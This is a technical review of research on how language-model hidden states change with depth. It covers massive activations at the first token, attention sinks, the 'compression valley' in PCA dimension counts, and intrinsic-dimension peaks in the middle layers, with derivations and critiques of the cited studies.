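*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, an October 2025 paper by Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, attributes the compression to a massive activation at the first token. The researchers, two of whom also worked on *Layer by Layer*, support this explanation with a theorem and with experiments that remove the activation. They then use it to divide the model's work into three phases, an account they call Mix-Compress-Refine.

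The first phase covers up to about 20 percent of the layers, and in some models only one layer. In this phase, attention heads spread their attention widely, and tokens gather information from their context. The researchers measure this with a mixing score, the average entropy of the attention weights for each token. The score is high when a head attends equally to all available tokens and zero when it attends to only one. The early layers score above 0.7.

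The second phase begins when the massive activation appears and lasts until about 85 percent of the way through the model. The mixing score drops to between 0.3 and 0.4 because many heads attend mostly to the first token. That token's value vector is close to zero, so these heads add almost nothing to the residual stream. The researchers argue that this prevents repeated mixing from blending the tokens together. The MLPs continue to process each token separately, and a few dominant directions retain the high-level context.

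The massive activation fades in the last phase, mostly because the other tokens' vectors grow. The first token's vector goes from more than 1,000 times the size of the others to less than ten times. Many attention heads switch to narrow patterns, such as attending to the current or previous token, and the model computes the details needed to predict the next token. The exception is Bloom-1.7B, which lacks the rotary position encoding that the other models use. Its late layers return to broad mixing.

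The researchers also found that the second phase varies with the text. They compared prompts that produced strong and weak attention sinks, drawn from 20,000 educational web texts. Both groups had nearly the same amount of mixing in the early layers, but attention to the first token differed considerably in the middle and late layers. So the model adjusts how much it mixes depending on the text. This comparison measured attention, so it doesn't show what the compressed hidden states keep. In a given model, the massive activation appears at the same layer whatever the text.

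### How performance changes with depth

Layers in the three phases should be good at different tasks, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* tests this with two groups of tasks. For next-token prediction, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's hidden states, skipping the layers in between. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. On Wikipedia text, perplexity fell from more than 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end, and in several models it improved most sharply in the last phase.

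They applied the same lens to four sets of multiple-choice questions. In the larger models, accuracy stayed mostly flat until 40 to 60 percent of the way through the layers and then rose quickly.

The results differed when the researchers trained a linear probe on each layer to answer the same questions. The probes' accuracy peaked between 25 and 75 percent of depth and then declined. The researchers also repeated the 32 MTEB tasks with larger decoder models. Performance peaked in the same range, where it was 10 to 20 percent higher than in the early and late layers.

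| Task | Method | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Logit lens | Perplexity falls from over 10,000 to 10–25, often fastest near the end |
| Multiple-choice questions | Logit lens | Accuracy stays flat to about 40–60% of depth, then rises |
| Multiple-choice questions | Linear probe | Accuracy peaks at 25–75% of depth, then declines |
| 32 embedding tasks | Hidden states as embeddings | Performance peaks at 25–75% of depth |

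The contrast between the two methods on the multiple-choice questions is the most informative result, because both methods used the same questions and difficulty therefore can't explain it. The middle layers must contain information about the answers that the model's output step can't yet use. The logit lens is somewhat biased against early layers, whose hidden states may have a different format from the final ones, so the researchers also tried the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. They tested it on three models and saw no meaningful difference in the pattern.

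This pattern is harder to attribute to compression. The second phase covers about 65 percent of the model, so a peak in the middle half of the layers would almost certainly fall inside it, whatever caused the peak. The rise in multiple-choice accuracy, one of the clearest changes in what the model can do, also begins in the middle of the second phase, where neither the massive activation nor the entropy marks a boundary. The researchers acknowledge this delay and suggest, perhaps rightly, that the MLPs need several layers to process the compressed signal.

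### What the accounts predict

If the June 2025 reading is right and the collapse is what separates grammar from word identity, models without a collapse should separate them less cleanly. Lexemes should also become harder for probes to identify at the layers where the dimension count falls, and perhaps easier again where it rises. Li and Subramani's results do not support the first prediction. Halfway through BERT-Base, which has no collapse, their linear probe identified 67 percent of lexemes and 98 percent of inflections, almost the same as in GPT-2 Small (67 and 97 percent), which has one.

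On this reading, the tight subspace holds the grammar, so removing the few directions with the most variance should make inflection much harder for a probe to recover. If a probe works just as well without them, the model keeps inflection in the low-variance directions that k90 leaves out. If lexemes are entangled but still present, a suitable non-linear probe should recover more of them than a linear one in the collapsed layers.

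The main test of the information-bottleneck account is whether the middle layers lose information. If they do, details that don't help predict later tokens should be hard to recover from those layers by any method, even after rescaling the hidden states so that every direction has equal variance. The account also implies that preventing the entropy dip should remove at least part of the middle layers' advantage on embedding tasks. If the full advantage remained, the dip would not be its cause, even though the two occur at similar depths.

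Mix-Compress-Refine predicts more precisely when embeddings should start to benefit from compression. The massive activation appears at layer 5 in Pythia-410M but at the first layer in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so Llama's embeddings should benefit earlier. If compression is what makes the middle layers' embeddings good, suppressing the massive activation should weaken them.

Llama is also a useful test because its classification differs between the accounts. Li and Subramani's count shows no collapse in its middle layers, so under the June reading, grammar and word identity should separate less cleanly in Llama than in GPT-2 or Qwen2.5. But Llama is one of the most strongly compressed models by the entropy measure in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, which includes the first token.

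## The view that a few extreme activations produce the low count

The low count could also come from a few extreme tokens. If one token in a hundred lies very far from the rest, most of the variance lies in that token's direction, and PCA returns one dimension however varied the other tokens are. Massive activations put some tokens that far away, and these activations persist through the middle layers, where the count falls. On this view, the count is little evidence of how the model represents ordinary words.

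### Where the large values appear

Sun, Chen and colleagues, who introduced the term "massive activation", ran LLaMA2-7B on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each and compared the hidden states of all 32 layers. The large values appeared suddenly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. In LLaMA2-13B, they appeared in layer 4. Because the values arise within one layer, they can't have built up slowly over many layers.

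For a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B's hidden states at one layer contain about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are massive. Their values hardly vary from text to text. The two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. The researchers therefore compare them to bias terms, constants that a network adds whatever the input.

The large values always occupy the same few coordinates in a given model. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) lists three each for GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, with values of around 3,000. The tokens that carry them differ more between models, as Sun, Chen and colleagues found:

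| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | GPT-2, LLaMA2-13B, MPT |
| First token, and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B |
| First token, punctuation, line breaks, and some words such as "and" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

### How a feed-forward step produces them

In most models, the large values come from the feed-forward step of an early layer. Llama-type models use a gated version of this step:

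$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

Here $h$ is the normalised vector of one token. The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each turn it into a longer vector. The model applies SiLU to the vector from $W_{\text{gate}}$, multiplies the result by the vector from $W_{\text{up}}$ coordinate by coordinate ($\odot$), and uses $W_{\text{down}}$ to return to the original width. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Both factors can grow with the input, so their product can grow with its square.

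Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out what this means for LLaMA2-7B. For each coordinate $k$ that becomes massive, the output is approximately

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a large number fixed by the weights and $s$ is a direction of length 1, which they call the spike direction. Normalisation gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so a vector that points exactly along $s$ makes the squared term equal to $d$, or 4,096 in this model. For a vector in a random direction, it averages 1. A token can thus produce an output thousands of times larger than another just by pointing the right way. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same $s$, which explains why they become massive together and in almost fixed proportions.

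This formula assumes that SiLU leaves the gate vector roughly unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked this assumption in six models, and only LLaMA2-7B came close to meeting it. In LLaMA2-7B, the gate vectors before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the similarity was 0.23, and SiLU reduced the vector's length by about 84 percent.

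They propose that a single coordinate of the input controls the output. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is coordinate 894. When they gave the model five random tokens, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that coordinate and values below 2 in magnitude in all others. The other four tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in coordinate 894. When they fed random vectors directly into the feed-forward step, moving a vector's largest number to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to either of two other coordinates did not.

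Their theorem explains why. If one input coordinate has the value $x$ and the others stay fixed, then for large $x$

$$F(h) \approx x^2\,y^*$$

where $y^*$ is a vector that depends only on the weights. SiLU removes the negative entries of the gate vector, so the theorem doesn't need the assumption that failed in Qwen. For coordinate 894, a single column of $W_{\text{down}}$ dominates $y^*$, and that column has almost all its weight in a few places. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the controlling coordinate is 1395, and its value has to be strongly negative instead of positive. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some models may need an account with several such coordinates.

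The learned scale factors in normalisation also contribute to massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traced the first token through Qwen3-4B and found that, in the layer where these activations arise, the scale factors amplify the first token's vector more than other tokens' vectors. In all of these explanations, the weights determine the pattern of large values, and the token mainly determines whether it appears.

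The first token triggers the pattern reliably because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight on itself is always 1, so the attention step applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this map steers the vector towards $s$. When they placed each vocabulary entry at the first position, 98.4 percent developed massive activations in Qwen2.5-7B and 99.8 percent in Llama-3-8B. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Full stops and line breaks behave similarly in some models because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

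### How the values persist and disappear

The residual stream carries these massive activations through the middle layers. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, later steps typically change the affected coordinates by amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the activations themselves. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested the residual stream's role by removing the residual connections. Massive activations still emerged in early layers, but they largely stopped spreading to later ones.

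Near the end of the network, one or more steps cancel the massive activations by adding numbers of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the feed-forward steps of layers 4 and 5 introduce the massive activations, and the feed-forward step of layer 27 and the attention step of layer 28 cancel them. In LLaMA2-13B, the cancelling steps are in layers 39 and 40. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaMA's 39th and 40th layers generate new massive activations rather than carrying them over from earlier layers. This may be the same cancellation, because cancelling a very large number requires adding another very large number.

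Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the late change mostly to growth in the other tokens' vectors. The two accounts are compatible, since one is about a few coordinates and the other is about the lengths of whole vectors. Either change makes the extreme tokens less extreme relative to the rest, which fits Li and Subramani's observation that the dimension count recovers in the very last layers.

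Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models to see which parts of the design affect large activations. The largest activation in their standard model was 3,818. When they normalised the output of each step before adding it to the residual stream, the largest activation fell to 520, and the model predicted text slightly better. When they instead replaced normalisation with a function that limits each coordinate separately, the largest activation fell to 153, again with no loss in prediction. A model with only attention layers reached 637, but its values built up gradually. Feed-forward steps are therefore an efficient source of large values, but not the only one. If extreme tokens cause the middle-layer collapse, the models with small activations should not have one. The researchers did not count dimensions, so this remains a prediction.

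### How a few tokens can determine the count

The effect on PCA follows from the way variance adds up when the data fall into two groups. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the tokens is displaced by a distance $D$ from the rest, all in the same direction, and that the variance inside the groups totals $W$. The overall mean then lies $fD$ from the centre of the ordinary tokens and $(1-f)D$ from the centre of the displaced ones. The distance between the groups contributes

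$$(1-f)(fD)^2 + f\big((1-f)D\big)^2 = f(1-f)D^2$$

to the total variance, all of it along one direction. PC1 has at least as much variance as any other direction, so

$$\text{PC1 share} \ge \frac{f(1-f)D^2}{f(1-f)D^2 + W}$$

If 1 percent of the tokens in a sample are displaced by 1,000 units and $W$ is 100, the displacement contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 9,900 to the variance, and adding $W$ brings the total to 10,000. PC1 therefore accounts for at least 99 percent of the variance, so k90 is 1.

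If the other 100 units of variance were spread equally over 1,000 directions, the ordinary tokens alone would have a k90 of 900, and adding the displaced 1 percent would reduce it to 1. Subtracting the mean doesn't prevent this, because it shifts both groups equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

The next table gives the lowest possible PC1 share for other values of $f$ and $D$, with $W$ still at 100:

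| Share of tokens displaced | $D$ = 100 | $D$ = 300 | $D$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 90% | 99% |

Distance matters more than the number of tokens because variance grows with the square of the distance. At a distance of 1,000, about one token in 1,100 is enough to bring k90 down to 1.

The values that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B allow a rough estimate of PC1's share of the variance in a real model. The model's two massive coordinates, at 2,557 and −1,507, displace a token by about 2,970 units. In a text of 4,096 tokens, displacing the first token and the first full stop contributes about 4,300 to the variance. If each of the model's 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.3, the value the researchers report for a coordinate of median size, the rest of the variance is about 370. PC1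 would then have about 92 percent of the total. In a text of 128 tokens, the same two tokens would be a larger fraction of the sample, and PC1 would have 99.7 percent. A collapse can therefore appear stronger in short texts even if the model represents ordinary tokens in the same way.

Measured PC1 shares are in this range. For *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan collected hidden states at the middle layer for 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and subtracted the mean before applying PCA:

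| Model | PC1 share at the middle layer |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% |

By this measurement, k90 is 1 in every model in the table except the two Gemma models. Llama-3.1-8B is close to GPT-2, although Li and Subramani found a collapse only in GPT-2. The researchers attribute the high shares to massive activations, but a high share doesn't prove that a few tokens cause it. One coordinate that varied widely across all tokens would also produce a high share. To tell these cases apart, researchers must remove the few extreme tokens and count the dimensions again.

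### One extreme token in a single prompt

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a related result for the hidden states of one prompt, without subtracting the mean. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{T-1}$ are the hidden states of the prompt's $T$ tokens at one layer, with $x_0$ for the first token. The theorem uses four quantities:

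- $M = \lVert x_0\rVert^2$ is the squared length of the first token's vector.
- $R = \sum_{i\ge1}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others.
- $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$.
- $\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\ge1}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$ measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. It is 0 if they are all perpendicular to it and 1 if they all lie on the same line.

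The proof starts from a standard fact about the largest singular value: $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest value that $\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ can take for any vector $v$ of length 1. Any particular choice of $v$ therefore gives a lower bound. Choosing the first token's own direction, $v = x_0/\lVert x_0\rVert$, projects every row onto that direction:

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge \sum_{i\ge0}(x_i\cdot v)^2 = \lVert x_0\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\ge1}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i = M + \alpha R$$

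The squared singular values add up to the squared lengths of all the rows, which is $M + R$. Dividing by this total and writing $c = M/R$ gives a lower bound on the share of the top direction:

$$q_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{M+R} \ge \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

As $c$ grows, the bound approaches 1 whatever the value of $\alpha$. A bound on entropy follows. If the top share is at least $p = (c+\alpha)/(c+1)$ and the matrix has rank $r$, the entropy is highest when the remaining $1-p$ is divided equally among the other $r-1$ directions:

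$$H \le -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

Suppose a prompt has 101 tokens, and the first token's vector has length 1,000 while the other 100 each have length 10. Then $M$ is 1,000,000, $R$ is 100 × 100 = 10,000 and $c$ is 100. Even if $\alpha$ is 0, the top direction has at least 100/101 of the total, or 99 percent. The entropy is at most 0.101, so the effective rank is at most 1.11.

The other 100 vectors hardly affect this result. The effective rank is 1.11 if they are all perpendicular to each other and 1.06 if they all lie along one line perpendicular to the first token. Without the first token, it would be 100 in the first case and 1 in the second. So we can't tell from an entropy this low whether the words in a prompt all point in different directions or all point the same way.

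Centring would make almost no difference in this example, because the first token is far from the mean as well as from zero. After centring 100 perpendicular vectors, PC1 would still account for 99 percent of the variance. Prompt length matters more, since if the prompt had 10,001 tokens of the same kind, $c$ would fall to 1 and the bound to 50 percent.

The theorem considers one extreme row, but some models have several extreme tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that $n$ extreme tokens would confine most of the total to at most $n$ directions, so the entropy would stay low. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that different tokens with massive activations point in almost the same direction, so the entropy may stay close to its value for a single direction. A second extreme token in nearly the same direction would raise $\alpha$ and keep the bound near 1.

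### Measurements and an ablation

To test whether real models behave this way, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models (Pythia-410M, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-7B and Bloom-1.7B) on the 7,500 training examples of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. At each layer, they calculated the length of the start token's vector and the matrix-based entropy of the whole prompt. They correlated the changes in these two quantities from one layer to the next, which emphasises sudden jumps. The average correlation was −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models, so entropy usually fell at the layer where the start token's vector grew.

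Llama-3-8B fitted least well. Its start token is extreme in almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate. Gemma-7B reached low entropy differently. All its vectors are long at first, and the model then shortens all except the start token's. This is consistent with the theorem, which depends on the ratio $c$, not on any vector's absolute length.

The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The start token is one of the rows used to calculate the entropy, so the entropy has to fall once that row is long enough. The measurement shows that the row does get long enough in these models. On 100 texts, the theoretical limit for Pythia-410M nearly matched the measured entropy in the middle layers, which confirms that the start token alone can account for the dip there.

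The researchers also removed the large values at their source. In the first layer of Llama-3-8B, they deleted the feed-forward step's output for the start token and left the rest of the model unchanged. The start token's vector then stayed at most about twice as long as the others, and entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. The attention sink also disappeared. Normally, at least 85 percent of heads in the affected layers send a large part of their attention to the start token, but none did after the deletion.

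In Qwen2-7B, they had to delete the feed-forward outputs of layers 4 and 5, the same two layers where Sun, Canziani and colleagues located the source in Qwen2.5-7B. In Pythia-410M, they had to delete the feed-forward outputs of four layers. In both models, deleting one layer's output only partly reduced the compression, and deleting the full set eliminated it.

These ablations show that the entropy dip depends on the start token's massive activation. In the normal model, the other tokens could be as varied in the middle layers as they were before, with the dip coming entirely from the start token's row, or they could be more alike, with the massive activation hiding the change. The ablations can't distinguish these possibilities because they alter the computation as well as the measurement. Without the attention sink, later tokens distribute their attention differently, and their hidden states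 may change. It would be more informative to leave the model intact and exclude the start token's row from the entropy calculation.

The entropy that remains after the ablation, 0.5, is also hard to interpret because its unit is unclear. If it is in bits, the effective rank is only about 1.4, so the ordinary tokens would still lie mostly along one line through zero, perhaps because they share a large average vector that centring would remove. But the paper's plots of entropy for the six models show a normalised measure. If 0.5 means half of the highest possible entropy, a prompt of 200 tokens would have an effective rank of about 14. The ablation clearly raises the entropy in either case.

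Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless interpret the dip, in their Mix-Compress-Refine account, as the model compressing the text and using the compressed form. Their theorem doesn't support this interpretation, because it applies equally to 100 mutually perpendicular token vectors and 100 identical ones.

### The large values in Li and Subramani's data

In the later version of their paper, Li and Subramani measured the large activation values that they connect with the collapse. The largest value in the middle layers was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which collapses, and about 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, which doesn't.

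Values this large could easily produce the low count. If one of the 54,816 words had a value of 8,000 in a coordinate where all the others were near zero, it would add about 1,170 to the total variance, as much as 1,170 coordinates with a variance of 1 each. A value of 40 would add only 0.03.

Despite the low figure for Llama, almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first in Llama-3-8B, and the model has a PC1 share of 97 percent in Delisle and Tan's data. The start token probably explains the difference. Li and Subramani took hidden states only at nouns, verbs and adjectives. If they used Llama's tokenizer in the normal way, the massive activation in each sentence was at the start token, which wasn't in their sample. Qwen has no start token, so the first token in a sentence such as "Dogs bark" is a noun, and its massive activation would be included in the PCA along with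 the ordinary words.

The corpus has 8,415 English sentences, so up to 15 percent of the words could be the first in their sentence. The true share must be lower, because many sentences begin with words like "the" or "she", and a first word that the tokenizer splits is represented by its last token, which isn't in first position. But in the two-group calculation, a fraction of a percent is enough. If this explanation is right, the contrast between Qwen and Llama in Li and Subramani's results comes from the models' tokenizers and doesn't require either model to compress its words more than the other.

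Li and Subramani don't say which words had the large values, and a maximum doesn't show whether one word or thousands came close to it. This matters because language models also have outlier features, which are coordinates that are fairly large for many words. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten of these in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none was a coordinate with massive activations. If the variance in Qwen comes from a few first words, the dimension count should be high once those words are removed. If it comes from a coordinate that varies over most words, removing the first words will leave the count low, and it will rise only when that coordinate is rescaled or removed.

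## The view that middle layers are high-dimensional

Nearest-neighbour methods give their highest estimates of dimension at the depths where Li and Subramani's PCA count falls sharply. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a broad peak in intrinsic dimension halfway through Pythia-6.9B, where the PCA count is one. They argue that models do their main linguistic analysis in the layers at this peak.

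On this view, hidden states take more numbers to describe in the middle layers than in the layers before and after, which is the opposite of a bottleneck. "High-dimensional" here means high relative to those other layers. The estimates are on the order of ten, while the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates.

### The peak in intrinsic dimension

Cheng and colleagues studied five models: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. All five have 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, so their profiles can be compared layer by layer. The text came from Bookcorpus (novels), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and the Pile (web pages, code, books and other sources). The researchers took 50,000 sequences of 20 words from each collection and divided them into five groups of 10,000.

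They kept one hidden state per sequence at each layer, so each point in the cloud represents a different passage of text. They chose the last token's hidden state because it is the only one that can use information from the whole sequence. The results were very similar when they repeated part of the experiment with sequences of 128 words.

They estimated the dimension with Gride, which works like TwoNN but compares more distant neighbours. For each model and text collection, they looked for a range of neighbours over which the estimate stayed about the same, often around the 32nd neighbour. Halving or doubling the neighbour number barely changed the profiles.

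In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak near the last layer, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo.

The peak depends on the model having learned to process language. It was absent early in Pythia's training and grew as training went on. It also disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words of each text collection before cutting it into sequences. Shuffling leaves the frequency of every word unchanged, so the peak can't come only from the variety of words in the sample.

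One possible problem with the shuffling test is that the researchers chose the neighbour distance separately for normal and shuffled text, and Gride's estimate can depend on that choice. But for Bookcorpus in OPT and Pythia, they used the same distance for both versions, and normal text still had a clearly higher peak.

### What changes at the peak

Cheng and colleagues next asked whether the model treats text differently in these layers. They compared layers with a measure called information imbalance. For each sequence, it takes the nearest neighbour in layer $A$ and finds that neighbour's rank in layer $B$, where rank 1 is the nearest:

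$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N} \times (\text{average rank in } B \text{ of the nearest neighbours in } A)$$

With 10,000 sequences, an average rank of 50 gives an imbalance of 0.01, so neighbours in $A$ are also close in $B$. If the two layers were unrelated, the average rank would be about 5,000 and the imbalance about 1.

The imbalance from each layer to the first layer was highest around the peak. Sequences that were close together around the peak were often far apart in the first layer, so the model had rearranged them according to something other than their initial representation. Different models also arranged the sequences similarly at their peaks, although some pairs of models had similar arrangements in other layers too.

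To find out what the new arrangement reflects, the researchers trained small MLP probes on five tasks:

| Task | What the probe has to determine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of five length ranges the sentence is in | Falls sharply from about the start of the peak |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | Falls before and during the peak, then tends to recover |
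| Bigram shift | Whether two adjacent words have changed places | Reaches about its maximum in the peak |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | Reaches about its maximum in the peak |
| Odd man out | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | Reaches about its maximum in the peak |

Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of comments followed the same pattern as the last three tasks. The researchers conclude that the peak is where the model moves from the surface of the text to its syntax and meaning.

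In most of the models, the match in depth is weak evidence because the peak covers more than a third of the layers. Any ability that developed gradually and levelled off before the middle would probably do so inside the peak. OPT is more informative because its peak comes about ten layers later and its probes also take longer to reach their maximum, but it is only one model. Accuracy on the last three tasks stays high after the peak, so the model doesn't need a high intrinsic dimension to keep this information, even if it needs one to extract it.

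The researchers also compared the peaks with surprisal, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. Models with earlier peaks had lower surprisal (a rank correlation of 0.65, p = 0.01). Higher peaks also went with lower surprisal, but this correlation was weaker and not significant at the usual level (−0.46, p = 0.09). Each correlation used 15 points (five models on three text collections each), and points from the same model aren't independent. OPT's late peak could account for much of the first correlation. Cheng and colleagues say a causal test would have to remove layers or restrict their dimension while the model processes text.

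### Meaning in the valley after the peak

In an earlier study, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of peak but located meaning in the low-dimensional layers that follow it. They mainly studied ESM-2, a family of protein models, and Image GPT, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each protein or image and applied TwoNN to the averages.

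In the protein models, the intrinsic dimension rose to between about 20 and 32 in the first third of the layers, depending on model size. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the network. In the larger image models, it peaked early at about 30, fell to a minimum of about 22 at 40 percent of the depth, and then rose to a second, shallower peak.

To find which layers represent meaning, the researchers measured how many of each protein's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same superfamily, a group of proteins with a common ancestor. They excluded close relatives, so a high score depended on relationships that are hard to detect from the amino acid sequences. The score rose during the peak in dimension, reached about 80 percent in the low-dimensional layers and fell to about 40 percent by the last hidden layer. In the largest image model, the share of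 neighbours from the same category was highest near the minimum in dimension, at 35 percent.

Their evidence on language was preliminary. In Llama-2-70B, they measured whether neighbouring sentences expressed the same sentiment. The dimension profile had three peaks and two minima, and the sentiment score was highest at the first minimum, 30 percent of the way through the model.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes partly from differences in method. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and looked for meaning in nearest neighbours, whereas Cheng and colleagues used last tokens and trained classifiers.

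An example shows why the second difference matters. Suppose that two classes of sentences are one unit apart along one direction, and that the sentences also vary with a standard deviation of 1 in other directions unrelated to the class. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, however many unrelated directions there are. But with 1,000 sentences, the share of nearest neighbours that belong to the same class would fall from nearly all with five unrelated directions to about 60 percent with 30, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

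Both groups could therefore be right. The model could extract a property while the dimension is high, and that property could dominate the distances once other variation has shrunk. This would also fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that their probes stay accurate after the peak. The model would be compressing its representations, but to more than one dimension. Even the protein models, which had the deepest valley, kept at least five dimensions.

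### Later profiles

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) estimated the dimension of vectors in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. They took the vectors at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and used three nearest-neighbour estimators, including TwoNN and Gride. Most estimates were between 5 and 37.

Joshi and colleagues found a clear hump in the dimension of the MLP outputs. The dimension of the hidden states changed more smoothly, and often in one direction, so these results support a peak in the hidden states less strongly than Cheng and colleagues' data do. On science and mathematics questions, accuracy measured with the logit lens rose most sharply just after the hump. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a correlation, not as evidence that the change in dimension leads to the answer.

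The mix of words in a sample can distort these profiles. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found that nouns in Qwen3-8B appeared to have a much higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions. Their sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind and 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

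The reversal happens because occurrences of the same word tend to be close together. Suppose a sample has 10,000 tokens, with 100 nouns occurring 100 times each. If Gride compares a token's 32nd and 64th neighbours, both will usually be the same noun as the token, so the estimate reflects how one noun's hidden state varies with its context. If it compares the 128th and 256th, both will usually be different nouns, because the token's noun occurs only 99 other times, and the estimate reflects how different nouns are arranged. In general, for $N$ tokens and $n$ equally frequent words, the change begins when the farther neighbour's rank reaches $N/n$.

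Osman and colleagues tested eight models and found this transition where the formula predicted it. In Qwen3-8B, the main model they examined, the middle peak appeared on both sides of the transition, so it isn't a by-product of the mix of words. A second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers only for samples at the transition, and they consider it an artefact. Cheng and colleagues' late peak may have a similar cause, since their samples contained both common and rare last words, but nobody seems to have checked this.

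They also found that in Qwen3-8B's early and middle layers, almost all of a noun's nearest neighbours were other occurrences of the same noun. In the final layer, the proportion fell to 20–40 percent in the most varied samples. Hidden states in the middle layers therefore still cluster tightly by word, even though they have absorbed a good deal of context.

The exact values are uncertain. Osman and colleagues cite a 2026 critique by Schulte and Rügamer, who argue that common estimators don't track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations. That studies agree on a peak in the middle layers is better evidence than any single number, but a bias that varied from layer to layer could also change the shape of a profile.

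### Why linear and non-linear counts come apart

Lee and colleagues applied PCA and TwoNN to the same last-token hidden states, so differences in the text can't explain why the two methods gave different results. They generated sentences from a template with 12 slots, such as a job, an action or a colour, and 50 possible words for each slot.

In the most varied version, they chose the word for each slot independently, which gave 12 free choices per sentence. In other versions, they tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three free choices but kept the same words and word frequencies. They also made a copy of each version with the words in each sentence shuffled. Shuffling destroyed the meaning but preserved the differences in surface variety between the versions, which they measured by the text's size after gzip compression.

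Across Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the number of principal components needed for 99 percent of the variance grew in proportion to the width of the hidden states, while the TwoNN estimate stayed around ten. Wider models apparently spread their hidden states over more directions without giving them more ways to vary locally.

The two measures also differed on the shuffled sentences. By the end of training, the TwoNN estimate reflected how many meaningful combinations the sentences allowed. Throughout training, the PCA count reflected surface variety, which shuffling doesn't remove. Lee and colleagues conclude that non-linear dimension is related to meaning and linear dimension to form.

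If the researchers are right, a low PCA count is a poor measure of how much meaning a layer represents. Their conclusion rests mainly on artificial sentences, although they repeated key measurements on text from the Pile. Their PCA threshold of 99 percent is also much stricter than the 90 percent used to measure the reported collapse, so their linear count could behave differently from k90.

### A PCA count that rises in the middle

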